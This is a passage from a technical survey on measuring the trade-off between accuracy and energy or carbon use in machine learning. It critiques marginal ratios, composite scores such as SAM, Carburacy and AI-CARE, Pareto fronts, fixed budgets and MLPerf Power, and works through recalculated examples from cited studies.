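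The paper gives an error of about 3 points for each accuracy, but this is the typical error on one of the nine tests. If the tests are independent, the error of their average should be about a third of that. Accuracy then contributes an error of about 26% to the last marginal ratio, instead of the nearly 80% found by applying the published figure to the average. Llama 3.1 8B's 7% lead over Qwen3 4B on the plain ratio is then larger than chance would explain, though still within the distortion that CodeCarbon could cause.

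The marginal ratio's weakness is that it depends on the baseline. Qwen3 14B scores 132 against Llama 3.1 8B, 252 against Llama 3.2 3B and 691 against Qwen3 8B. The last score is inflated because Qwen3 8B is a poor baseline, less accurate than Llama 3.1 8B and using more energy. Anyone can therefore make a new method look good by comparing it with an inefficient old one.

Changing the baseline can also reverse a ranking. Gemma 2 9B ranks above Qwen3 14B when the baseline is Llama 3.2 1B (591 versus 524 points gained per extra kWh), but below it when the baseline is Llama 3.2 3B (216 versus 252).

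The marginal ratio, which divides the difference in accuracy by the difference in energy, can't show which model is better when one is more accurate and also uses less energy. Llama 3.1 8B is 2.46 points more accurate than Qwen3 8B and uses 0.028 kWh less, so the ratio is −88. Swapping the two models also gives −88. When two methods use almost the same energy, the ratio can be very large, whether positive or negative.

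Jung (2024), in *Carbon Intensity-Aware Adaptive Inference of DNNs*, used a marginal ratio with carbon instead of energy. Jung simulated an image-recognition service that runs a large network when the grid is clean and a smaller one when it isn't, and compared it with running ResNet50, a standard network, all day. Switching between networks cut errors by 8.00% for an extra 1,532 grams of carbon dioxide a day, or 5.2% per kilogram. Running the larger ResNet152 all day cut them by 16.58% for an extra 5,720 grams, or 2.9% per kilogram. The comparison is fair because both ratios use the same baseline, but it doesn't show whether ResNet152's larger cut in errors is worth the extra carbon.

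The best baseline is often the same model with one setting changed. Yang and Armour repeatedly doubled the amount of text that models could write before giving an answer. In the last doubling, one model (Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) needed 1 Wh for each extra point on AIME, and another (GLM-5.3-Flash) needed 239 Wh. Each setting was compared with the previous one, which left little room to choose a flattering baseline.

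### Averaging over several tests

Most comparisons use more than one test, and there are two natural ways to combine them. One is to calculate the plain ratio for each test and take the mean. The other is to add up all the correct answers and divide by all the energy. Suppose methods X and Y each answer 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones:

| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 90 correct, 10 Wh | 90 correct, 20 Wh |
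| Hard questions | 50 correct, 500 Wh | 50 correct, 250 Wh |
| Mean of the two ratios | 4.55 per Wh | 2.35 per Wh |
| Ratio of totals | 0.27 per Wh | 0.52 per Wh |

X has the higher mean of the ratios, but Y gives just as many correct answers with about half the energy. The mean depends almost entirely on the easy questions because their ratios are so much larger. Gaps of this size are common in practice. Yang and Armour found that the median energy per correct answer ranged from 0.12 Wh on an instruction-following test to 5.9 Wh on a programming test. In a mean of ratios, the first test would count about 50 times as much as the second.

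The ratio of totals is the right choice for someone whose work has the same mix of easy and hard questions as the tests. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), which measured models that read text and images on small devices, calculates it by dividing the total energy for all 25 questions with a definite answer by the number the model got right. For a different mix, the totals need different weights.

Yang and Armour use a third option, the geometric mean of the energy figures, which treats every test as equally important however much energy it takes. For two tests, this is the square root of the product of the two figures. X and Y tie on this measure because 10 × 500 and 20 × 250 both equal 5,000.

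These choices matter most when the methods being compared are close. Yang and Armour's configurations ranked almost the same by total energy as by geometric mean, with rank correlations of at least 0.985. In the three mathematics tests by Powers and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B beats Qwen3 4B by a factor of 3.2 with either of the first two methods.

Sudhi and colleagues combine their medical results in yet another way, by averaging accuracy over nine tests. Six of these are small sets that together hold fewer than a quarter of the questions, while the energy figure is a total for all nine. Their points per kWh therefore don't exactly measure correct answers per kWh. If we keep the same answers and meter readings but weight every question equally, using the question counts listed in the paper, Qwen3 14B leads Llama 3.1 8B by about 8 points instead of 5, and the marginal ratio between them rises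 from 132 to about 207 points per kWh.

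## Which other formulas have been proposed, and do they hold up?

Several groups have tried to improve on the plain ratio with a composite score, which is any formula that combines accuracy and energy or emissions into one number. Most of these scores fix one fault and introduce another. One ranks the same methods differently in joules than in kilowatt-hours. In several others, adding a third method can reverse the order of the first two. The formulas that avoid both faults are fairly simple, and most depend on a number that somebody has to choose, such as an exponent or a price.

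### Raising accuracy to a power

Accuracy has too little influence on the plain ratio. One fix is to raise accuracy to a power before dividing by energy, as Greeness, the score that counts both training and use, does with its exponent τ. A method that uses twice as much energy as another needs 1.41 times the other's accuracy to get the same score when τ = 2, but only 1.07 times when τ = 10.

The choice of exponent can decide which method wins. Take the four ImageNet classifiers from the previous section, each using ten times as much energy as the one before:

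| Exponent τ | Classifier that ranks first |
|---|---|
| Below 3.3 | 40% |
| 3.3 to 27 | 80% |
| 27 to 68 | 87% |
| Above 68 | 90% |

Wang and Zilberman (2025), in *Data-Centric Strategies for Carbon-Efficient Carbon-Intensity Forecasting*, use a formula of the same kind, although it looks different. They compared programs that forecast the carbon intensity of the British grid, and scored them like this:

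**score = accuracy × (emissions ÷ median emissions)^−0.1**

Accuracy here is one minus the forecast's average percentage error. Raising the score to the tenth power gives a constant times accuracy^10 ÷ emissions, so the score ranks methods exactly as τ = 10 would. The median cancels when we compare two methods, so neither changing the units nor adding another method can change their order.

The choice of median changes the scores. XGBoost, a widely used forecasting program, scores 0.939 in one of the paper's tables and 0.846 in another, with the same accuracy and emissions in both. The first table uses the median of 20 forecasts by different programs, and the second seems to use the median of five versions of XGBoost. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same reference value.

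The exponent of 0.1 penalizes emissions only mildly. In the hourly forecasts, ARIMA, an older statistical method, emitted about 2,700 times as much carbon as XGBoost, which lowered its score by 55%. Wang and Zilberman recommend an exponent between 0.05 and 0.2, partly because it preserves the rankings among the most accurate models. That is an odd reason, since the score is supposed to help determine whether those rankings should change.

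*NetScore* (2018) also squares accuracy. It divides the result by measures of the network's size and the computation it needs, then takes the logarithm of the ratio. Changing the units adds the same amount to every score, so the order stays the same. If a formula instead divides by the logarithm of energy, changing the units can change the order.

### The Sustainable-Accuracy Metric

Gowda and colleagues wanted a score that would penalise heavy electricity use without making the least power-hungry model win every time. Their Sustainable-Accuracy Metric, or SAM, is:

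**SAM = 5 × accuracy⁵ ÷ log₁₀(training energy in kWh)**

They applied the formula to six methods trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs in which a program has to label every pixel. Accuracy means the average overlap between the areas a program labels and the correct ones. Mask2Former reached 82.2% accuracy using 48.5 kWh. The fifth power of 0.822 is 0.375, and five times that is 1.876. Dividing by the base-10 logarithm of 48.5, which is 1.686, gives a score of 1.113.

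The formula uses the number of kilowatt-hours without its unit, so the result depends on the unit chosen. The table below shows all six scores recalculated with the same energy in joules and in megawatt-hours (MWh).

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Energy (kWh) | Score using kWh | Score using joules | Score using MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former | 82.2 | 48.5 | 1.113 | 0.228 | −1.43 |
| BiSeNet | 77.7 | 27.0 | 0.989 | 0.177 | −0.90 |
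| DeepLabv3 | 81.3 | 79.5 | 0.935 | 0.210 | −1.62 |
| PSPNet | 80.2 | 67.9 | 0.906 | 0.198 | −1.42 |
| SETR | 81.6 | 1,243.4 | 0.585 | 0.187 | 19.12 |
| Segmenter | 81.3 | 1,243.6 | 0.574 | 0.184 | 18.76 |

BiSeNet falls from second place to last when we switch to joules, although each method's energy use is unchanged. In megawatt-hours, the two methods that used by far the most electricity rank first and second, and the other four have negative scores.

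Converting to joules multiplies every energy figure by 3.6 million, which adds 6.56 to every logarithm. SETR's logarithm is 2.16 times BiSeNet's in kilowatt-hours but only 1.21 times in joules, so the conversion greatly reduces SETR's penalty for using much more energy. It also reverses the ranking of the two video classifiers discussed earlier. The version that started from CLIP used five times as much electricity and scores lower in kilowatt-hours (0.209 against 0.222) but higher in joules (0.078 against 0.072).

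Gowda and colleagues list "always non-negative" among the metric's properties, but this holds only above 1 kWh. At exactly 1 kWh, the formula divides by zero. Below 1 kWh, the score is negative, and higher accuracy lowers it further. A model that reaches 80% accuracy using 0.5 kWh scores −5.4, while one that reaches 90% using 0.4 kWh scores −7.4, even though it is more accurate and uses less energy.

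Training runs of under 1 kWh are common for small models. In the earlier table of CIFAR-100 networks, five of the six methods took less than 0.3 kWh to train. DARTS, the architecture search that came last on Greeness, took 4.35 kWh. It would be the only method with a positive SAM score, so it would rank first.

The fifth power doesn't do what its designers intended either, which was to reward an improvement from 80% to 90% more than one from 30% to 40%, because they considered it harder. A quotient depends on the proportional gain, which is larger from 30% to 40%. A method that uses 100 kWh and improves from 80% to 90% can use up to about 4,000 kWh before its score falls below where it started, while one that improves from 30% to 40% can use up to about 270 million kWh. Any other positive exponent would also favour the improvement at the lower end.

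Gowda and colleagues chose the exponent of 5 partly by looking at the results. With lower exponents, a small network called MobileNet v2 always ranked first among the image classifiers, "regardless of more recent research findings", but with 5, the newer EfficientNet v2 ranked first. The multiplier, also 5, only makes the scores larger. They concede that neither number has any intrinsic meaning.

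They also argue that the logarithm makes the metric robust, because differences between GPUs or batch sizes barely affect the score. But the logarithm shrinks the effect of real energy savings just as much. Cutting a training run from 1,000 kWh to 250 kWh raises the score by 25%, the same as improving accuracy from 80% to 84%.

### Carburacy

Moro, Ragazzi and Valgimigli (2023), in *Carburacy*, proposed what they call the first carbon-aware accuracy measure. They designed it for programs that summarise long documents, though it works with any quality score between 0 and 1. Their numerator is e raised to the power log₁₀(quality), which is the same as quality^0.434, so the formula simplifies to:

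**Carburacy = quality^0.434 ÷ (1 + β × emissions in kg)**

Adding 1 to the denominator avoids SAM's problem. The score can't be negative, and a method with no emissions keeps its numerator. The constant β sets the scale at which emissions start to matter. If β is 1, a method that emits a few grams loses almost nothing, while one that emits a kilogram loses half its score.

An exponent below 1 shrinks differences in quality, whereas SAM's exponent of 5 magnifies them. Moro and colleagues wanted to reward proportional gains, because going from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles the quality while going from 0.70 to 0.75 raises it by only 7%. At the top of the scale, gains in accuracy can therefore offset only a small increase in emissions. For example, an improvement from 80% to 90% raises the numerator by 5%.

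The paper calculates one score for training and another for inference, then combines them with a harmonic mean, an average that lies closer to the lower of the two. It leaves out pre-training, partly because many later projects share it and partly because developers rarely publish the figures. The paper gives β as 1 for training and 100 for inference, but its published training scores match β = 3. The table shows one model, LED-base, trained to summarise US government reports using different numbers of examples.

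| Training documents | Quality (%) | Training emissions (kg) | Published score | Score with β = 1 for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.85 | 0.0005 | 53.2 | 53.2 |
| 100 | 42.17 | 0.0058 | 64.4 | 64.8 |
| 1,000 | 42.81 | 0.0633 | 60.0 | 63.5 |
| 10,000 | 45.67 | 0.5322 | 38.3 | 53.8 |

Training on 100 documents ranks first with either value of β, which supports the paper's main finding that few examples give the best trade-off. But training on 10,000 documents ranks far below training on 10 in the published scores, and slightly above it when the scores are calculated with the value of β that the paper states.

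The unit matters here too, because β is expressed per kilogram. Someone who enters emissions in grams has to divide β by 1,000. Otherwise the training score for 10 documents would be almost four times the score for 100.

Ghinassi, Catalano and Colella (2024), in *Efficient Aspect-Based Summarization of Climate Change Reports with Small Language Models*, show how much a formula's scores depend on β when it is applied to a new task. They measured the emissions from generating just ten tokens, so that models would not be penalized for writing longer summaries. The small language models emitted between 0.04 and 0.06 grams each. With β = 100, these emissions lower each model's score by less than 1%, so the ranking among these models depends almost entirely on quality. For a separate experiment on finding relevant paragraphs, the researchers raised β to 10,000 because the emissions were on a different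 scale.

Setting β to 10,000 instead of 100 would have greatly changed the results of the first experiment. GPT-4 would have needed about 2,200 times the smallest model's quality score to tie with it, instead of 2.1 times. Both figures rely on an emissions value for GPT-4 of roughly 3.9 grams, which was guessed from its presumed size.

Carburacy is also hard to interpret as an accuracy. In one of the paper's tests on film reviews, a classifier with an effectiveness of 89.64% gets a Carburacy of 95.12, because the formula raises effectiveness to the power of 0.434, which makes any number between 0 and 1 larger.

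### Modelling how errors fall

In *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED*, Eimler, Erle and colleagues (2026) proposed several measures for researchers who use AI in education. One is training emissions divided by accuracy, which they warn is likely to reward under-trained models. Another uses a logarithm to convert that ratio to a scale from 1 to 10, and they present it only as an illustration.

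Their most interesting suggestion starts from an assumption about learning. Suppose that each gram of emissions removes the same fraction of a model's remaining errors. Then a single constant, k, describes how efficiently the model learns:

**k = −ln(1 − accuracy) ÷ emissions**

(The paper leaves out the minus sign, but k would be negative without it.) For a simple model trained to classify breast tumours, the paper reports a k of 2.04 million per kilogram. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) by k gives 0.34 milligrams, so on this assumption every 0.34 milligrams of emissions halves the error rate, which is a clearer meaning than most other formulas have.

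The assumption is hard to meet, though. If a model is wrong 20% of the time, doubling its emissions has to bring the error rate down to 4% to keep k the same. Error usually falls more slowly than that, so k still tends to favour stopping early. Applying the formula to the four ImageNet classifiers, with energy in place of emissions, gives 0.51, 0.16, 0.02 and 0.002, and the 40% classifier ranks first again. A model that gets every test question right has an infinite k, however much it emitted. Eimler and colleagues say that the assumptions need refining.

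### Weighted sums

Instead of dividing, we can give accuracy and energy a weight each and add them up. Yang and colleagues suggested this for uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, where accuracy may matter more than energy. Their score measures how far a model falls short of an ideal one that is always right and uses no energy:

**score = 100 − (W × E ÷ N + (1 − W) × (100 − A))**

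A is accuracy as a percentage, E is the model's energy use, N is the highest energy use among the models compared, and W is a weight between 0 and 1 that the user chooses.

Energy has little effect on the score in the printed formula, because E ÷ N can't exceed 1 while the accuracy term can reach 100. With W = 0.5, going from the most wasteful model to one that uses no energy changes the score only as much as one point of accuracy does. The paper explains that N keeps the score in the same range, so the formula should probably multiply E ÷ N by 100.

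With that correction, classifier A (87% and 3 kWh) scores 43.5 and classifier B (85% and 0.3 kWh) scores 87.5 when only those two are compared. If someone adds a third classifier that uses 300 kWh, N rises from 3 to 300, A's score rises to 93.0 and B's to 92.5, and A ranks first. With the 10,000-fold range of energy in the ImageNet study, a model that used 100 times as much energy as the one that used the least would lose only half a point for it.

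AI-CARE, the tool from Santosh and colleagues, has the same weakness in a stronger form, because it rescales accuracy as well as emissions. Min-max normalisation turns the lowest value in the compared set into 0 and the highest into 1. The score is then:

**score = w × rescaled accuracy + (1 − w) × (1 − rescaled emissions)**

The weight w is 0.5 unless the user changes it. Suppose a small model is 70% accurate and emits 1 kg, and a large one is 80% accurate and emits 4 kg. Their scores depend on what else is in the comparison:

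| Third model | Small model's score | Large model's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% accurate, 5 kg | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 82% accurate, 100 kg | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The 60% model is worse than the other two on both counts, so nobody would choose it, yet including it puts the small model ahead. Replacing it with the 82% model puts the large model ahead. Someone could therefore get the result they wanted by choosing which models to include.

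The ranking reverses because the third model changes how many points of accuracy offset a kilogram of emissions, even though the weights stay the same. With equal weights, the full range of accuracy in the set counts as much as the full range of emissions. With the 60% model in the set, 20 points of accuracy count as much as 4 kg, or 5 points per kilogram. The large model emits 3 kg more than the small one, so it would need a 15-point lead in accuracy to make up for it, but its lead is only 10 points. With the 82% model instead, 12 points count as much as 99 kg, so a lead of 0.4 points would be enough.

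When only two models are compared and neither is better on both performance and carbon, equal weights always produce a tie at 0.5. Classifiers A and B would tie even if A used a million times as much energy. Santosh and colleagues describe a weight of 0.5 as giving performance and carbon equal weight, but its practical meaning depends on which models are compared. They intend the score only for cases that require a single ranking, and they also report the underlying accuracy and emissions.

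Normalisation doesn't change the ranking of models if it comes last. *Towards Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) first divides each model's emissions by its accuracy, which gives grams per accuracy point, and then rescales the results to run from 0 to 1. The rescaling can't reorder the models, because it is applied to a single number for each model and keeps larger numbers larger. But it hides how far apart the models are, because the worst always gets a 1, whether it emitted twice as much per point as the best or a thousand times as much.

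A weighted sum also works if it uses a fixed exchange rate instead of the range of the compared set:

**score = accuracy − λ × energy**

λ (lambda) is the number of accuracy points that one kilowatt-hour is worth. It has the same role as the price of an error in Zellinger and Thomson's method. Classifiers A and B tie when λ is 0.74 points per kWh. One point is 10,000 of the million photographs, so B is the right choice for anyone who would accept more than 7,400 extra mistakes to save one kilowatt-hour. Anyone using the formula must state λ openly, and adding more methods to the comparison can't change it.

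### Ratings by distance and by trend

In *Smart but Costly?*, Mehditabar, Mastropaolo and colleagues (2025) wanted to rate language models that write and describe code on a scale of 1 to 5, like the star ratings on household appliances. They rejected ratios because a ratio assumes that accuracy rises in proportion to energy, which it doesn't. They also rejected data envelopment analysis, a technique from operations research, as too sensitive to outliers.

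Mehditabar and colleagues also object to averaging accuracy and energy efficiency. Suppose both are scored from 0 to 1. One model scores 0.5 on each, while another has the lowest accuracy and the highest efficiency, so it scores 0 for accuracy and 1 for efficiency. An ordinary average gives both models 0.5, which is too high for the second. A harmonic mean gives the second model 0, which they consider too harsh.

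They chose a middle way called Concentric Incremental Rating Circles, or CIRC. It first applies min-max normalisation to accuracy and energy, and subtracts the normalised energy from 1 to get efficiency. It then measures each model's straight-line distance from the ideal point, where both are 1:

**distance = √((1 − accuracy)² + (1 − efficiency)²)**

The greatest possible distance is √2, or about 1.41. CIRC divides this into five equal bands, each 0.283 wide, and gives a 5 to models in the nearest band and a 1 to those in the farthest. The model with 0.5 on both measures is 0.71 away and gets a 3. The efficient but inaccurate model is 1 away and gets a 2.

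The ranking reverses under CIRC as it does under AI-CARE, because both normalise in the same way. When the comparison includes the 60% model, the small model from the example above is 0.5 from the ideal point and scores 4, while the large one is 0.75 away and scores 3. When the 82% model replaces the 60% model, the small one scores 2 and the large one scores 5.

Mehditabar and colleagues present the fixed bands as a strength, since a model's rating doesn't change when they add another model within the existing ranges of accuracy and energy. They acknowledge that they have to recalculate when a model falls outside those ranges. This is likely to happen often, because a new model tends to attract attention when it is more accurate than the old ones.

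They tested the problem by removing each of their 22 models in turn and recalculating the other 21 ratings. On a code-writing benchmark, CIRC ratings changed by an average of 0.024, and they concluded that the ratings were stable. But recalculating from their table shows that removing the most accurate model, Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct, raises 10 of the other 21 ratings by one. Averaged over all 462 recalculated ratings (22 removals times 21 models), those ten changes come to 0.022, so removing this one model accounts for nearly all of the average change.

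Their other method, Observation to Expectation Rating, or OTER, compares each model's accuracy with what is typical for models of similar efficiency. It fits a downward-sloping curve through the normalised results, after setting outliers aside, and then calculates:

**raw score = actual accuracy ÷ accuracy expected at that efficiency**

If the curve predicts 0.6 and a model reaches 0.75, its raw score is 1.25, or 25% better than expected. OTER divides the range between the lowest and highest raw scores into five equal intervals to get the ratings.

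This method addresses the complaint about ratios because it estimates from the data how much accuracy usually changes with efficiency. It therefore rates models relative to one another, so a model's rating can fall when other models improve. An exceptional model can also stretch the scale. If raw scores run from 0 to 2, a raw score of 1.25 earns a 4. If one model reaches 5, the same 1.25 earns a 2, even if the expected accuracies stay the same. OTER excludes outliers when fitting the curve but includes them when setting the scale. On the code-writing benchmark, more than half of the models received the lowest rating, which Mehditabar and colleagues attribute to a single strong competitor.

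Another problem is that the least accurate model in the set always has a normalised accuracy of 0, and so a raw score of 0. If the models' accuracies range from 80% to 90%, the model at 80% gets the lowest OTER rating however little energy it uses.

The curve depends on settings such as how flexible it is and which models count as outliers. Mehditabar and colleagues tried 358 combinations of these settings. On average, 96.5% of the ratings stayed the same, and in the worst case 81.8% did, or 18 of the 22 models. OTER seems less sensitive to its settings than to which models are compared.

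### Four tests

The table below shows whether each formula passes four tests. Changing the units should not change how the methods rank, and neither should adding or removing other methods. A method that is more accurate and uses less energy than another should always score higher. Finally, a reader should be able to say in words what the score means.

| Formula | Same order in any unit? | Same order whatever else is compared? | Better on both counts always scores higher? | Readable meaning? |
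|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if τ = 1 |
| Wang and Zilberman's score | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| *NetScore* | Yes | Yes | Yes, for size and computation | No |
| Emissions per accuracy point | Yes | Yes | Yes (lower is better) | Yes, before rescaling |
| SAM | No | Yes | Only above 1 kWh | No |
| Carburacy | Only if β is converted too | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training constant k | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if errors fall as assumed |
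| Yang and colleagues' weighted score | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AI-CARE | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CIRC | Yes | No | No, ratings can tie | No |
| OTER | Yes | No | No, ratings can tie | Yes, before conversion to ratings |
| Accuracy minus λ × energy | Only if λ is converted too | Yes | Yes | Yes |

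## Is a curve or a fixed budget better than a single score?

A curve is better than a single score for publishing results, because readers can apply their own priorities to it. A method is on this curve, called the Pareto front, if no other method does better on either accuracy or energy without doing worse on the other. Finding the curve doesn't require choosing an exponent, weight or price to combine the two measures. If the application already sets a limit, such as a battery's capacity or a required accuracy, comparing methods at that limit is simpler.

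### Building the front

To find the front, we sort the methods from lowest energy to highest, putting the more accurate one first when two use the same energy. A method is on the front if it is more accurate than every method before it. The table shows the result for the 13 medical models that Sudhi and colleagues tested, before fine-tuning.

| Model | Energy (kWh) | Accuracy (%) | Highest accuracy so far (%) | On the front? |
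|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.012 | 40.69 | 40.69 | Yes |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.015 | 24.89 | 40.69 | No |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.022 | 60.87 | 60.87 | Yes |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.022 | 48.73 | 60.87 | No |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.023 | 54.83 | 60.87 | No |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.023 | 27.30 | 60.87 | No |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.026 | 51.18 | 60.87 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.038 | 69.59 | 69.59 | Yes |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.040 | 68.56 | 69.59 | No |
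| Gemma 3 4B | 0.046 | 55.15 | 69.59 | No |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.060 | 69.06 | 69.59 | No |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.066 | 67.13 | 69.59 | No |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.077 | 74.73 | 74.73 | Yes |

Four models remain. If the measurements are right, someone who cares only about accuracy and energy has no reason to choose any of the other nine.

A new method can remove others from the front. When Sudhi and colleagues added the fine-tuned versions, Qwen3 14B without fine-tuning dropped out because the fine-tuned Qwen3 8B scored 76.89% using 0.064 kWh. This comparison leaves out the 1.986 kWh that fine-tuning took. The smaller model would have to run the whole test about 150 times to save that much energy, so the front, like a ratio, depends on the system boundary.

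### How certain is membership?

Qwen3 4B misses the front by 0.002 kWh and one point of accuracy, and correcting an error in either figure could put it on the front. The standard error of each model's average accuracy is about 1 point. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, and there is roughly a one-in-four chance that Qwen3 4B is really more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B.

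The energy gap is about 5%. Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues found a standard deviation of at most 1.5% in their measurements with CodeCarbon, the tracker used in the medical study, so random variation alone probably doesn't explain the gap. A consistent error that differs between the two models could explain it.

Gemma 2 9B uses 58% more energy than Llama 3.1 8B and scores half a point lower on accuracy. By the same reasoning, there is about a one-in-three chance that it is the more accurate of the two and belongs on the front. Even then, it would probably add very little accuracy for the extra energy.

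Rounding can also change which models are on the front. Sudhi and colleagues list energy to the nearest 0.001 kWh, which makes Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 3B look equal. Their more precise figures put Qwen3 0.6B about 0.0002 kWh (1%) lower, which is enough to put it on the front although it is 12 points less accurate. They report that nine of the 26 versions are on the front, but the rounded figures give only eight.

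A small accuracy gap doesn't prove that two models are equally good. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends that anyone claiming "same accuracy, less energy" declare beforehand how large a difference still counts as the same. The 95% confidence interval for the difference then has to lie within that margin. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, the interval runs from about 1.8 points in Qwen's favour to 3.8 in Llama's. With a margin of 2 points, the data show neither that one model is more accurate nor that the two are equivalent.

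### Which member does a single score choose?

The method with the highest plain ratio of accuracy to energy is always on the front, because any method that beat it on one measure and was no worse on the other would have a higher ratio. The same is true of any score that rises whenever a method improves on one measure without getting worse on the other. Two such scores can rank different methods first, but both methods will be on the front.

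The linear score from the previous section, accuracy − λ × energy, makes that choice through the price λ. Two neighbouring models tie when the price equals the marginal ratio between them, so the marginal ratios calculated earlier show where the choice changes:

| Price (accuracy points per kWh) | Model chosen |
|---|---|
| Below 132 | Qwen3 14B |
| 132 to 545 | Llama 3.1 8B |
| 545 to 2,018 | Llama 3.2 3B |
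| Above 2,018 | Llama 3.2 1B |

With a penalty of 300 per unit, for example, Llama 3.1 8B scores 69.59 − 300 × 0.038, or 58.2. Qwen3 4B comes second with 56.6, followed by Llama 3.2 3B with 54.3 and Qwen3 14B with 51.6. This score therefore shows how close a model came to first place.

Any weighted sum of accuracy and energy sets an exchange rate between them, even if nobody states it. With AI-CARE's equal weights, the rate is the range of accuracy divided by the range of energy. For the 13 medical models, this is 49.84 points divided by 0.065 kWh, or 767 points per kWh, and Llama 3.2 3B ranks first. Removing the two Gemma 3 models that score close to chance lowers the rate to 524 points per kWh, and Llama 3.1 8B ranks first instead.

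Some methods on a front can't get the best linear score at any exchange rate between energy and accuracy, though a fixed budget could still select them. With the more precise energy figures, Qwen3 0.6B is one of these methods. It beats Llama 3.2 3B only if a kilowatt-hour is worth tens of thousands of accuracy points, and at that rate Llama 3.2 1B beats them both.

### Fixed budgets and fixed targets

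With a fixed energy budget, the best method is the most accurate one that stays within the limit. On the medical test, that is Llama 3.2 3B if a run may use up to 0.03 kWh, and Llama 3.1 8B if it may use up to 0.05 kWh. A fixed budget suits a drone or an implant, where the battery sets the limit.

A carbon budget works the same way but also depends on the grid. At 328 grams per kWh, the German figure that Sudhi and colleagues give, 10 grams of emissions allow 0.030 kWh, and Llama 3.2 3B wins. At Sweden's 36 grams, the same budget allows 0.28 kWh, so all 13 models fit and Qwen3 14B wins.

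The opposite approach is to fix the accuracy and minimize the energy used. Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that makes millions of predictions a day and has to satisfy at least 90% of users. Its developer can choose the configuration that reaches 90% with the least energy.

A small change in either the budget or the minimum accuracy can change the result abruptly. Lowering the energy budget for the medical test from 0.038 to 0.037 kWh cuts the best accuracy from 69.6% to 60.9%. Researchers should therefore show results for a range of limits when the application doesn't set one.

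Arputharaj, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Green Federated Learning via Carbon-Aware Client and Time Slot Scheduling*, simulated federated learning, in which computers in different places train a shared model, each on its own data. They fixed a carbon budget for training and used real carbon-intensity records. Their method lets computers wait for cleaner electricity. It also gives each one a share of the budget so that the model still learns from data in places with dirtier grids. The method was more accurate than alternatives without waiting across a wide range of budgets. Its lead was largest when the budget was tight, so a comparison at one generous budget would have understated the benefit.

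### The area under the curve

The area under a curve summarizes it as a single number. Dividing that area by the largest budget gives the average accuracy available over all budgets up to that limit, counting accuracy as zero where the budget is too small for any model. With more than two measures, the equivalent of the area is a volume, called the hypervolume.

The result depends on where the curve stops. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, used the hypervolume to compare language representations by accuracy and complexity. They point out that the measure is undefined unless complexity has an upper limit. The same is true of energy, and the choice of limit can decide the winner. Here are the three Llama models and the five Qwen3 models from the medical test, with each family treated as one method:

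| Largest budget (kWh) | Llama, average accuracy (%) | Qwen3, average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 53.8 | 46.8 |
| 0.25 | 64.5 | 65.8 |

Llama is better at small budgets, but Qwen3 has the most accurate model. Their averages are equal when the limit is about 0.19 kWh, and higher limits favour Qwen3, although no model in either family uses more than 0.077 kWh. Pimentel and colleagues advise against publishing the hypervolume without the curves, because it too is a single number.

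### MLPerf Power

The largest set of energy comparisons at fixed quality comes from MLPerf Power. Each test specifies a task, a model and a minimum accuracy, and entries below the minimum don't qualify. For most inference tests, the score is the number of inputs processed per joule, calculated as inputs per second divided by power in watts. For training, the score is the total energy of the whole run.

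Tschand and colleagues analysed 1,841 results from 60 systems, which ranged from sensors drawing microwatts to large computing clusters. Of these results, 590 came from data-centre inference, 792 from edge devices, 447 from tiny devices and only 12 from training.

Some tests set two accuracy targets, which shows how much more energy the last bit of accuracy takes. For BERT, an older language model, entries must keep either 99% or 99.9% of the original model's accuracy. Data-centre systems were on average half as efficient at the higher target. They could meet the lower target using 8-bit whole numbers, but at first needed 16-bit numbers to meet the higher one. Newer chips that handle 8-bit floating-point numbers could meet the higher target with about 85% of the efficiency they had at the lower one. The energy needed for extra accuracy therefore depends on the hardware as well as the model.

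Even when quality is fixed, training can involve a trade-off between time and energy. When companies fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using 64 times as many accelerators cut the training time by 93% but used 3.8 times as much energy. Ranking those runs by energy alone would put the slowest first, so a buyer who also cares about speed would need the Pareto front of time and energy.

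MLPerf Power is less useful for comparing machine-learning methods than for comparing hardware and software, because the entries in each test run the same model. With two targets, the curve also has only two points. Tschand and colleagues recommend adding measures of the energy needed for each improvement in accuracy. Participation is also a problem, because only two entries in the September 2025 inference round, from Lenovo and GATEOverflow, included power measurements, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025).

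Contests use similar rules to compare models. The Sustainable AI Coalition's *FAQ SHEET* for a two-round contest describes a "quality gate" based on secret benchmarks. Energy use across all the benchmarks then counts towards the final ranking. The organisers don't divide it by the number of tokens, so a model that writes long answers gets no credit for using little energy per token. Hugging Face's *Announcing the winners of the Frugal AI Challenge* reports that judges assessed 64 entries to the January 2025 contest on both accuracy and energy.

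### Tuning and routing with energy in mind

Developers can also look for a front while they design a model. Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues built ECOpt, a program that adjusts a model's settings for accuracy and energy together. It measures a few designs, predicts which untested ones would most enlarge the hypervolume, and measures those next. In one experiment it tried 200 of 7,680 possible image classifiers and found a front of seven, the most accurate of which scored 76.09%.

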